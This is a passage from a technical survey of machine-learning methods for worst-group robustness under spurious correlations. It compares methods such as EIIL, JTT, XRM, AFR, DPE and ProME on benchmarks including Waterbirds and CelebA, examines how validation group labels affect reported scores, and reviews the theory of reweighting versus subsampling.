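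Three other results support this explanation. Classifier retraining apparently balances the classes of the training set instead, where 95% of birds are on the matching background, and it scored 76.3% on Waterbirds. DFR lost its 12.6 points on CelebA, where balancing the classes does not balance the groups. Hill and colleagues found that refitting the last layer helps only when the held-out data have better-balanced groups. DFR's 89.0% is therefore poor evidence of how well the method works when the groups are unknown.

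*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a similar result for POTER, a method that reweights training data using a reference set. The standard version uses a group-labelled validation set both as the reference and to choose the model, and reaches 90.9% on Waterbirds. A version without group labels uses the whole validation set as its reference and average accuracy to choose the model, and reaches 89.3%. The paper limits its conclusion to validation data that are representative of the test data. The standard version still reached 89.8% with only about 60 reference examples, so a few well-chosen examples worked about as well as the whole validation set without group labels.

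NICO++ has a similar advantage. Yang and colleagues reserved 25 validation images for each combination of class and context, which required knowing the contexts.

An evenly split validation set also contains more examples of the rare groups, which matters even when group labels are available. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images. If the groups had the same proportions as in the training set, about 14 of these images would show waterbirds on land, and a single image would change accuracy on that group by 7 points. A ranking of dozens of models by that accuracy would depend largely on luck.

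*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case of this kind. It tested methods that find a direction in a network's features corresponding to the spurious cue and then correct for it. With true group labels, the model with the best validation score had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on test data, while another model that differed only in how it computed the direction reached 81.1%. The study attributes the wrong choice to the validation set having very few minority examples.

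### Inferring groups for validation

If the validation set is skewed and has no group labels, one can try to infer the groups and then choose a model by its accuracy on the worst inferred group. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) infers groups by clustering the training images by their neural features and assigning the validation images to the same clusters. The paper reports that choosing a model by its accuracy on these inferred groups was effective in its experiments.

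Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, assume that the validation data have the same skew as the training data, which makes their problem harder than the usual Waterbirds test. Their method, uLA, obtains a substitute for the attribute. It first trains an encoder on the images without labels, then freezes the encoder and fits a linear classifier on top to predict the class. A classifier this simple should rely on the easy cue and treat the exceptions like mislabelled examples. On Waterbirds, it would tend to predict "waterbird" for any bird on water, so its prediction can stand in for the background.

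A second network then trains with this substitute. If the attribute $z$ were known, the model during training would be

$$p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\propto\exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\log\hat p(y\mid z)\big),$$

where $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's score for class $y$, and $\hat p(y\mid z)$ is how common that class is among training examples with attribute $z$. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. If the network gives both classes the same score for a bird on water, the formula already predicts "waterbird" with 85% probability. The network therefore gains little by learning the background and has to explain what remains, which is mostly the bird. After training, uLA drops the second term and uses the network's scores alone. Since $z$ is unknown, the method replaces it with the first classifier's prediction.

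The first classifier stays fixed, so its predictions can also divide the validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues use these predictions to choose settings and when to stop training. LfF could not do this as easily, because its biased network keeps changing while the other network trains.

In the reported results, uLA matches or beats leading methods that use group labels for validation. Another test used photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. Every shape and every colour appeared in training, but some combinations appeared only in the test. uLA consistently improved on ERM here, while existing methods mostly did not.

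The design limits which groups uLA can find. Its substitute attribute is a predicted class, so it can reveal an attribute that is correlated with a class, such as the background in Waterbirds. It is unlikely to reveal a group of patients who are equally rare among the sick and the healthy. Using the same classifier for training and validation is also risky, because if it misses the spurious cue, training will not correct for that cue and the validation score will not show the failure.

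Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, start from a finished ERM network and retrain only its last layer. Their method, EVaLS, works as follows:

1. Divide the validation set at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, take the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss from each class. The high-loss examples should include many from minority groups, and the low-loss examples should come mostly from majority groups.
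3. Retrain the last layer on these examples, once for each candidate value of $k$ and the other settings.
4. Split the second part into two environments with EIIL, then divide each environment by class.
5. Keep the model with the highest accuracy on its worst environment.

The environments only have to differ enough in their share of minority examples, and don't have to match the true groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues call this difference the group shift. It averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations.

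To see why this could be enough, suppose minority examples make up 5% of a class but 30% of one of its environments. A classifier with 97% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority scores 95.2% on the class and 85.9% on that environment. Improving the minority's accuracy by 10 points adds 0.5 points to the class score and 3 points to the environment score. The environment score is six times as sensitive to minority accuracy as the class score, though less sensitive than the accuracy of the true group.

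Ghaznavi and colleagues report near-optimal worst-group accuracy without group labels on spurious-correlation benchmarks, including Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars. The Waterbirds result is the least informative, because both parts of the validation set inherit its evenly split backgrounds. For MultiNLI and CivilComments, where attribute or class imbalance dominates, they highlight a version, EVaLS-GL, that uses true group labels to choose the model. This fits their explanation that spurious correlations make the inferred environments differ. EIIL also works only if the ERM network has learned the spurious cue, as Creager and colleagues found on Colored MNIST.

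Ghaznavi and colleagues also point out that group labels cover only the attributes somebody thought to record, which is a reason to prefer inferred groups in some cases. In their dataset, each image has an ordinary photograph at the top, which determines the class, and a digit or a piece of clothing at the bottom. The lower image's type and colour are both spuriously correlated with the class, but the labels record only the type. Methods that relied less on these labels were better at reducing the network's dependence on the two cues together. If the validation set has labels for only one attribute, selection can therefore favour a model that still depends on another.

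Recent papers disagree on what a fair comparison requires. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose every method's stopping point, even for methods designed to work without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy when there are no group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT, EIIL and DFR as supervised by validation groups, separately from unsupervised methods such as ERM. The selection criterion can change the ranking. On CelebA in SubpopBench, JTT beats ERM by 8.4 points when models are selected using group labels, but loses by 9.3 points when they are selected by worst-class accuracy.

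## What the authors of environment-inference methods report

Papers that propose a substitute for group labels usually compare it with the labels. Creager and colleagues did this for EIIL on three datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | Same learner with the dataset's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| Colored MNIST | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |

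The first two rows give worst-group accuracy, with Group DRO as the learner. The third gives test accuracy, with IRM as the learner.

EIIL achieved about three quarters of the improvement that group labels made on Waterbirds and about two thirds on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the result with group labels is a fairly weak reference. EIIL trails it by 5.9 points, but trails Group DRO with the adjustment for group size, which reaches 90.5%, by 11.8 points. On Colored MNIST, EIIL's lead over training with the given environments is about as large as the standard deviations.

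EIIL also did well on census records that Creager and colleagues had altered so that race and sex predicted income in training but were misleading in the test. It scored 78.8%, compared with 31.1% for ERM and 61.3% for an earlier label-free method. Creager and colleagues did not run a version with true group labels.

None of these results were fully label-free. The researchers tuned every method on CivilComments by worst-group validation accuracy, and elsewhere they reused settings that had worked well in earlier research. They call the results an optimistic view of what invariant learning can do.

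### JTT's original scores and later reruns

Liu and colleagues originally reported much higher scores for JTT than later comparisons did. The original figures below are as quoted in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023). Each cell gives worst-group accuracy for ERM, then for JTT.

| Experiment | Group labels for validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean gain |
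|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | 72.6 → 86.7 | 47.2 → 81.1 | 57.4 → 69.3 | 67.9 → 72.6 | +16.2 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Yes | 85.5 → 85.6 | 79.7 → 75.6 | 61.3 → 67.8 | 67.6 → 67.5 | +0.6 |
| SubpopBench | Yes | 69.1 → 71.0 | 57.6 → 66.0 | 63.2 → 64.3 | 69.5 → 68.4 | +2.6 |
| SubpopBench | No | 69.1 → 71.2 | 57.6 → 48.3 | 63.2 → 51.0 | 66.4 → 65.1 | −5.2 |

JTT's gain over ERM mostly disappeared in both reruns that used validation labels, but for different reasons. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiment, JTT's mean score was 3.3 points lower than in the original, while ERM's was 12.2 points higher. In SubpopBench, JTT's was 10.0 points lower than in the original and ERM's was 3.6 points higher. So JTT's original scores are roughly reproducible with enough tuning, but the same tuning brings ERM's scores close to JTT's.

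### XRM: paired networks and flipped labels

EIIL and JTT usually depend on stopping the reference model's training early. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that using group-labelled validation data to choose when to stop defeats the purpose of inferring groups. In their Waterbirds example, earlier methods reach 79% with ideal stopping and 68% without it.

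Their alternative, cross-risk minimization (XRM), trains two networks that mislead each other:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of the two networks, which trains on it. The other network never does.
2. At each step, ask the network that does not train on an example to predict its class. If there are $K$ classes and the network gives its preferred class a probability of $p$, replace the example's label with that class with probability
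$$\frac{Kp-1}{K-1}.$$
3. Continue training on the changing labels until they settle.
4. Compare both networks' final predictions with the original labels. Put every example that either network gets wrong in one environment and the rest in the other.
5. Divide each environment by class and train a robust method, such as Group DRO, on the resulting groups.

With two classes, a prediction at $p=0.5$ never changes a label, while one at $p=0.9$ replaces it 80% of the time. Suppose one network relies on backgrounds and confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. The other network then probably trains on that image as a landbird, which strengthens its reliance on backgrounds. If the process works, the labels eventually match the background rather than the bird.

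XRM also has rules for choosing settings without group labels, so no step of the procedure needs them. For the paired networks, Pezeshki and colleagues discard the rare runs that misclassify a whole class, then keep the settings that leave the most labels flipped at the end. They choose the final model's settings by accuracy on the worst inferred group in the validation data.

The evidence for counting flips is the count's strong correlation with final worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but measuring that correlation required true group labels. On the image datasets, the paired networks were also only linear classifiers on a frozen pretrained network, which limits how many exceptions they can memorise. The method may therefore still control the reference model's capacity, but through its architecture instead of early stopping.

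### Does XRM match true group labels?

Pezeshki and colleagues report that XRM matches human annotation. They tested it with Group DRO, group reweighting and group subsampling, and averaged ten runs of each.

| Dataset | Group DRO, classes only | Group DRO, true | Group DRO, XRM | Reweighting, true | Reweighting, XRM | Subsampling, true | Subsampling, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 82.0 | 87.1 | 77.7 |
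| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 70.2 | 52.4 | 72.0 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 | 10.3 | 69.4 | 9.9 | 65.2 |

"True" means the labels or environments that come with each dataset.

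Group DRO averaged 78.1% over the seven datasets with XRM's labels and 70.1% with the supplied labels. Colored MNIST alone accounts for this lead. Without it, Group DRO did slightly better with the supplied labels, averaging 80.1% compared with 79.5% for XRM's.

The Colored MNIST result is not really a comparison with group labels either, because the dataset's two environments differ in how often colour matches the class but don't record whether it does for a given image. Colour predicts the class better than shape does in both environments, so a model trained with Group DRO still relies on it. Colour matches the class in 10% of test images, which is why the scores are about 10%. True group labels would have marked the mismatched digits directly, as XRM did.

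The evidence is much better on the four most common datasets, where Group DRO averaged 67.7% with only class labels, 80.4% with XRM's groups and 80.5% with true groups. CelebA is the most convincing case because its validation set, unlike that of Waterbirds, isn't evenly split. XRM fell short by 2.8 points on MetaShift, another image dataset, with standard deviations of about 1.

How close XRM comes also depends on which Group DRO scores it is compared with. Pezeshki and colleagues' own Group DRO runs scored 86.5% on Waterbirds and 73.4% on MultiNLI, while earlier papers report 91.4% and 77.7%. XRM is an average of 1.6 points behind the earlier papers' scores across all four datasets.

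The balancing methods can score much lower with XRM's groups than with true groups. On Waterbirds, the score fell by 5.3 points with reweighting and 9.4 with subsampling, and on CivilComments it fell by 26.5 points with subsampling. The apparent gain on MultiNLI comes from a true-label score with a standard deviation of 25.8 points, so some of those runs must have failed. The cause of the drops is unclear, because XRM separated the two rare Waterbirds groups well. One possibility is that the inferred groups also contain some common examples, which would affect a method with fixed weights more than Group DRO, which adjusts its weights during training.

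The inferred environments can be useful without resembling those defined by people. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The task is to classify images in a style that was absent from training. ERM scored 72.6% on the hardest style. CORAL, which aligns features across environments, scored 77.7% with the real styles as environments, 77.3% with XRM's environments and 71.6% with random ones. Yet in one of these experiments XRM had put every picture of a dog in the same environment, whatever its style. On DomainNet, which has six styles and 345 classes, average accuracy was 35.9% with XRM's environments and 42.0% with the real ones.

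The comparison with rival methods is less reliable than the comparison with true labels, because Pezeshki and colleagues mostly copied the rivals' scores. They describe JTT, at 58.9% (SubpopBench's result), as the second-best method without any group labels, but their table lists BAM at 79.8%, 0.6 points behind XRM.

Copied scores also conflict between papers. JTT's CivilComments score with validation labels is 64.3% in the XRM paper, which matches SubpopBench, but 69.3% in Qiu and colleagues' table. EIIL's CelebA score is 77.8% in the XRM paper and 83.3% in a 2026 paper on the ProME method, although Creager and colleagues did not use CelebA.

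### Weighting the last layer by mistakes

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu and colleagues, avoids early stopping in a simpler way. It sets aside 20% of the training set, trains a network by ERM on the other 80% until convergence, and then refits the last layer on the part set aside. The network can't have memorised those examples, so its mistakes on them still reveal what it finds hard. Each example gets a fixed weight

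$$\mu_i\propto\frac{e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{n_{y_i}},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of examples in that class. With $\gamma=0$ this is plain class balancing. With $\gamma=4.4$, an example at $\hat p=0.1$ weighs 34 times as much as one from the same class at $\hat p=0.9$. On Waterbirds, that setting gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to an even split.

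Qiu and colleagues report that AFR scores 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. DFR, which uses true group labels, scores 2.9 points higher on average and 6.3 points higher on CelebA. AFR's advantage is speed, since it adds about 6% to ERM's training time, whereas JTT triples it.

They also investigated why AFR falls short on CelebA. No value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups, because the second-worst group is 14 times as large as the group of blond men and gets most of the extra weight. When they used true group labels to balance the weights on the same data, worst-group accuracy reached 86%, so the weights account for about 4 points of the gap.

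Qiu and colleagues also trained a small network to find the most balanced weights it could from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but those weights didn't balance the groups either. A better formula would therefore not have helped much, and they conclude that any method that reweights by such predictions has this limit on CelebA. XRM's 89.1% doesn't contradict them, because XRM flips labels, which changes the predictions and may make them more informative about gender.

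AFR uses group labels to choose its settings, but on Waterbirds it hardly needs them. It did much better than ERM at every value of $\gamma$ from 0 to 30, and tuning on five labelled images gave nearly the full improvement. With so few labelled images, DFR, which trains on them, did worse than ERM.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* builds on AFR with a method called MARLA. It also holds out 20% of the training set and weights the examples by $e^{\gamma(1-\hat p_i)}$. Instead of refitting the whole last layer, it finds the $k$ directions in which the weighted features vary most, and learns a correction that depends only on those directions:

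$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}z(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ contains the original class scores, $z(x)$ the features and $V_k$ the chosen directions. Only the small matrix $A$ is trained. The idea is that hard examples share a few directions, and that a small correction is less likely to spoil what the network already does well. In the paper's experiments, retraining the full last layer instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert.

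MARLA provides a fairly clean estimate of how much validation group labels help one method. It averaged 78.6% on the four common datasets when selected by worst-class accuracy and 79.6% when selected by worst-group accuracy. The largest difference was 2.2 points, on CelebA. This is far less than JTT lost in SubpopBench, but the figures come from MARLA's inventors.

### An ensemble in place of inferred groups

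*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) presents DPE, a method that doesn't infer groups. DPE freezes an ERM network, replaces its last layer with 15 simple classifiers and averages their predictions. Each classifier has a learned point, or prototype, for every class and favours the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's features. To keep the classifiers from all learning the same thing, DPE trains each on a different class-balanced sample of the validation set and penalises prototypes that resemble earlier ones. If group labels are available, the samples can be balanced by group instead.

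To et al. report results for two versions of ERM. The weaker one comes from SubpopBench. The stronger one trains for longer and, on images, uses more random cropping and flipping.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 82.1 | 41.7 |
| Stronger ERM | 77.9 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
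| Stronger ERM with DPE, no group labels | 94.1 | 84.6 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 83.6 | 76.8 |
| Stronger ERM with DPE, validation group labels | 94.1 | 90.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 91.7 | 76.0 |

On CheXpert, better ordinary training (ERM) added 33.9 points, and DPE added another 1.2. If DPE were run on the stronger network and its rivals on the weaker one, the whole difference would appear to come from DPE. On CivilComments, DPE without group labels did not improve on the stronger ERM model.

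Group labels added 3.2 points on average across the six datasets, but the gap ranged from slightly below zero on CheXpert to 8.1 points on MetaShift. The true gap could be larger, because the paper's main text describes tuning by worst-group accuracy and gives no separate rule for the runs without group labels.

As with DFR, the Waterbirds score is the same in both conditions because that dataset's validation set is evenly split. The validation set is also a problem on NICO++, where DPE raised worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 50.0%. To and colleagues count this as progress on unseen attributes, but they train the new classifiers on validation data that include the groups missing from the training set, so those groups are no longer unseen.

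The ensemble explains only part of the improvement. On four datasets, using 15 prototypes per class instead of one raised the score by about 3 points (3.7% in relative terms). The full method improved on the stronger ERM by an average of about 11 points on those datasets, so most of the improvement seems to come from refitting a simple classifier on held-out, balanced data.

MARLA's ranking also depends on which DPE scores it is compared with. The MARLA paper reports that MARLA came first on five of seven datasets without group labels, but it uses DPE's scores on the weaker ERM. This is fair if MARLA started from a similar network. With DPE's scores on the stronger ERM, MARLA would be first on only three. Neither the MARLA paper nor the DPE paper includes XRM in its comparisons, although XRM's reported 89.1% on CelebA is well above both methods' scores without group labels.

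### ProME and what its environments contribute

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, infer environments from the network that they are training, and not from a separate reference model. After five passes of ordinary training, they average the features of each class to get a prototype $\mu_y$, and compute a margin for each example:

$$s(x,y)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_y\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x),\mu_{1-y}\big).$$

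An image has a low margin when it looks only a little more like its own class than like the other. The method puts the half of the training set with the lowest margins in one environment and the other half in a second. It then continues training with IRM's penalty and another penalty that discourages unequal losses between the environments.

These steps train ProME's features without group labels, but Wang and colleagues then use group labels to fit and select the final classifier. They save several versions of the network during training and refit the last layer of each on validation data balanced by true groups, as in DFR. They keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

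ProME's reported scores are 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The average of 87.0% is 3.1 points above that of the best competing method with the same access to labels. Most of this lead comes from CivilComments. On the other two datasets, ProME averages 91.2% and DFR, which starts from a plain ERM network, averages 90.6%.

The paper's own controlled tests suggest that the inferred environments contribute little to the final scores. This is the Waterbirds test, with three runs per version:

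| Version | Before refitting the last layer | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Environments from margins | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Environments from losses | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Environments from a separate, frozen model | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |

The environments matter before refitting, but afterwards the version without a penalty does as well as the others. In a shorter experiment on CivilComments, refitting reduced the spread between versions from 10.0 points to 0.3, so ProME's large lead on that dataset probably doesn't come from its environments. On CelebA, keeping several saved networks and choosing among them after refitting added 2.4 to 2.9 points, a gain that comes from using group labels for selection.

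The environments may also be less distinct than they look. Wang and colleagues report that birds on the wrong background make up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the other, but these figures must describe test images. Only 5% of training images have the wrong background, so such images can make up at most 10% of any half of the training set. Calculated from the paper's accuracy on the training split, the shares are about 9.6% and 0.4%.

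### The scores side by side

| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | ERM baseline (Waterbirds, CelebA) | Rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | XRM with Group DRO | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 66.4, 54.3 | Copied |
| None | MARLA | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 69.1, 57.6 | Mixed |
| None in fitting, selection unclear | DPE | 94.1 | 84.6 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 77.9, 66.5 | Copied |
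| Validation, to choose the model | EIIL | 78.7 | – | 67.0 | – | 60.3, – | None compared on these datasets |
| Validation, to choose the model | JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 72.6, 47.2 | Partly rerun |
| Validation, to choose the model | AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 73.4 | 72.6, 47.2 | Copied |
| Validation, to choose the model | MARLA | 90.7 | 85.0 | 72.9 | 69.6 | 69.1, 57.6 | Mixed |
| Validation, to fit and choose | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 | – | – |
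| Validation, to fit and choose | DPE | 94.1 | 90.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 77.9, 66.5 | Copied |
| Validation, to fit and choose | ProME | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | – | 74.9, 46.9 | Copied |
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 69.9 | 77.7 | – | – |

EIIL's CivilComments score comes from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The other methods use ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The DFR and Group DRO rows show published scores that Qiu and colleagues list for reference.

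Group DRO with full labels still leads every other method in the table only on MultiNLI, where it beats the best label-free score by 5.6 points. This fits SubpopBench's finding that group labels matter for attribute imbalance, which is harder to detect from class labels and a model's mistakes. On CelebA, label-free scores range from 82.8% to 89.1%, so whether the gap has closed depends on the method.

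"Mixed" means that the MARLA paper reran some competing methods and copied the scores for others. The paper labels its ERM and DFR scores as coming from its own runs, although they match SubpopBench's to the last reported decimal place.

### Results on data the inventors did not choose

A result in this table can show that a method closes the gap on a particular dataset. It is weaker evidence of how the method will perform on a new dataset, because its developers knew which attribute mattered and could check their designs against the true groups. Tests by other researchers on other data are better evidence of that.

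The MARLA paper tests AFR and JTT on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, where the groups combine age and sex. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 93.3% for ERM, 52.7% for AFR and 67.2% for JTT. With validation labels, AFR recovered to 87.6% and JTT to 90.2%, both still below ERM. There was little room for improvement on this dataset, and a high loss may mostly have marked patients who were hard to classify for reasons other than their group. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, AFR slightly raised worst-group accuracy without group labels, from 72.1% to 74.2%.

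The paper also tests model selection when the validation labels cover only some of the relevant groups. On CivilComments, it selected each model using labels for one identity, such as Black or Muslim, and then measured accuracy across all identities. AFR scored about 38% whichever identity was labelled, compared with 48% for ERM and 65–67% for MARLA. These numbers are not comparable with the paper's other CivilComments results, in which ERM scores 63.2%.

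Reruns by competing researchers are also biased, since they have little incentive to tune a rival's method. In the MARLA paper, SELF and EVaLS, two last-layer methods that did well in their inventors' tests, scored 43.6% and 58.3% on CelebA without group labels. SELF's average accuracy on MultiNLI fell to 45.6%, compared with 81.0% for ERM. A drop that large suggests unsuitable settings as much as a flaw in the method, but it does show that these methods can sharply reduce accuracy when tuned without group labels.

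Pezeshki and colleagues give the clearest example of their own method failing. They made four versions of the coloured digits, varying whether shape or colour is the reliable feature and which of the two better predicts the class during training.

| Reliable feature | Better predictor in training | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Shape | Shape | 67 | 82 | 85 |
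| Colour | Shape | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| Colour | Colour | 85 | 57 | 85 |

XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the spurious one. This assumption was correct when shape was reliable, and XRM beat ERM by 34 and 15 points. When colour was reliable, XRM trained the final model to ignore the correct feature and scored 35 and 28 points below ERM. Once the environments are pooled, the training data in the first and last rows are statistically identical, so no algorithm could determine from those data alone whether to use XRM or ERM.

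## What theory says about balancing and about inferred groups

Reweighting has a lasting effect only with regularisation or early stopping, while subsampling needs neither. Theory explains how the weights lose their effect and when they keep it. It also shows how errors in inferred groups reduce the benefit of balancing, and what conditions an inferred split must meet for a learner to find the right features with it.

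### Why weights can stop mattering

Take logistic regression on data that a linear boundary can separate. Once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its parameters lowers the loss further without moving the boundary. Without regularisation, the length $R$ of the parameter vector therefore keeps growing. When $R$ is large, the weighted loss is close to

$$\sum_i w_i\,e^{-R m_i}=\sum_i e^{-R\left(m_i-\frac{\log w_i}{R}\right)},$$

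where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $m_i$ its distance from the boundary. A larger weight has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $(\log w_i)/R$. Group reweighting on Waterbirds gives a waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and $\log 62$ is about 4.1. At $R=10$ that amounts to a shift of 0.41, and at $R=1000$ to a shift of 0.004. In the limit the shift vanishes, which leaves the maximum-margin classifier whatever the positive weights. Early stopping and weight decay prevent this by keeping $R$ small. Discarding an example sets its weight to zero, which no amount of further training can undo.

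Idrissi and colleagues show this on simulated data with a reliable feature, a spurious feature that is faster to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. A classifier using only the reliable feature would misclassify about one example in $10^{11}$. The classifier trained with ERM instead used the spurious feature for the large groups and memorised the small groups using the noise features. Group subsampling led the classifier to rely on the reliable feature. Group reweighting did too, but only with carefully timed early stopping.

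Deep networks followed the theory only in part. Under weak regularisation, group reweighting lost 12 points, ERM lost 9.4 and group subsampling lost only 1.5. Because ERM uses no weights, most of group reweighting's loss probably reflects the harm that memorising does to any method. The weights losing their effect could explain why reweighting lost more than subsampling, but a clearer sign of this is that reweighting's lead over ERM shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3.

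Two other results fit the theory less well. Class reweighting stayed more than 5 points ahead of ERM, although in theory its weights should also have lost their effect. These networks trained for a fixed number of passes, so they may have been far from the limit the theory describes. Class subsampling lost 8.5 points even though it discards examples, presumably because the examples it keeps still contain the spurious correlation.

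### When weights still work

If a linear boundary cannot separate the data, weights keep their effect. This is often the case in last-layer retraining, which fits few parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out the best weight for this setting. They assume two normally distributed classes, squared loss, and a fixed ratio $\delta$ of features to examples as both grow. If the rarer class makes up a share $\pi_+$ of the data and the other a share $\pi_-$, the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

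$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. The second is a correction that grows as examples become scarce. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, no finite weight equalises the errors.

One of the paper's simulated cases has a rarer class with 20% of the data, one feature for every five examples, and class means four standard deviations apart. The usual weight is then 4 and the corrected weight is 7. Solving the paper's equations gives these error rates:

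| Treatment | Error on the rarer class | Error on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Subsampling equalises the errors but hardly lowers the worse one, because it discards 60% of a small dataset. In this case, the usual weight provides almost all of the reduction in worst-class error that weighting can give. The corrected weight, which Stromberg and colleagues describe as much better, lowers that error by less than another 0.2 points.

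The correction matters less in real networks than the number of features suggests. Three directions captured 99% of the variation in the last layer of a network trained on CelebA, so $\delta$ is close to zero even with a few hundred examples. But with only 20 examples, the corrected weight gave clearly better worst-class accuracy than the usual one. The analysis covers classes, not groups, although the authors say group weights fit the same framework.

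### Why discarding data can help

On separable data, the advantage reverses, and discarding examples can improve the classifier. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues derive this from the position of the maximum-margin boundary. In one dimension, the boundary lies halfway between the closest training points of the two classes. The more examples a class has, the farther its most extreme example tends to lie from its mean, so the larger class pushes the boundary towards the smaller one.

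Suppose the two classes have 3,500 and 56 examples and are normally distributed, with means of −3.5 and 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme example is typically about 3.4 from the mean in the large class and 2.1 in the small one. The boundary is therefore about 0.67 too close to the small class, which raises that class's error from 0.02% to 0.23%. Subsampling the large class to 56 examples moves the boundary back near the middle, apart from chance variation.

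The error is ten times higher but still tiny, because a boundary can separate thousands of examples only if the classes lie far apart. In the paper's experiments, ERM's worst-group error on Waterbirds was 37%. The theory may correctly predict the direction of such a failure, but it does not explain its size.

The result also depends on the tails of the distributions. A uniform distribution has no tails, so the extremes of a large class and a small class both lie near the same fixed edge. Subsampling then does not reliably help and can make the boundary slightly worse. The abstract attributes the benefit of subsampling to "heavy tails", but the theorems cover only light-tailed distributions, such as the normal, and bounded ones, such as the uniform, not heavy-tailed ones such as the Pareto.

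With unequal groups inside equal classes, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Let $X_{\max}(n)$ be the typical distance of the most extreme of $n$ examples from the group's mean, and let $2\|\psi\|$ be the distance between the means for the two attribute values. If the large groups have $p$ examples each and the small groups $m$, the main condition is roughly

$$X_{\max}(p)-X_{\max}(m)\ \ge\ 2\|\psi\|.$$

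The extreme examples of the large groups then lie closer to the boundary than any example from the small groups. The small groups therefore have no influence, and ERM converges to the classifier that would be best without them. With groups of 3,500 and 56 examples, the left-hand side is about 1.3 standard deviations. The theorem therefore covers only attributes with a fairly weak effect on the features, and the effect of the background in Waterbirds may well be too strong for the theorem to apply.

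To test the theory, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduced a network's last-layer features to the four directions with the most variation and fitted a linear classifier to them. Subsampling the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The features had visible tails, as the theory requires. But unequal group sizes also distort the boundary when the classes overlap, whatever the tails, and reweighting would then help too. They did not try reweighting on these features, so the experiment does not show whether the tails were the reason subsampling helped.

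### Errors in inferred groups

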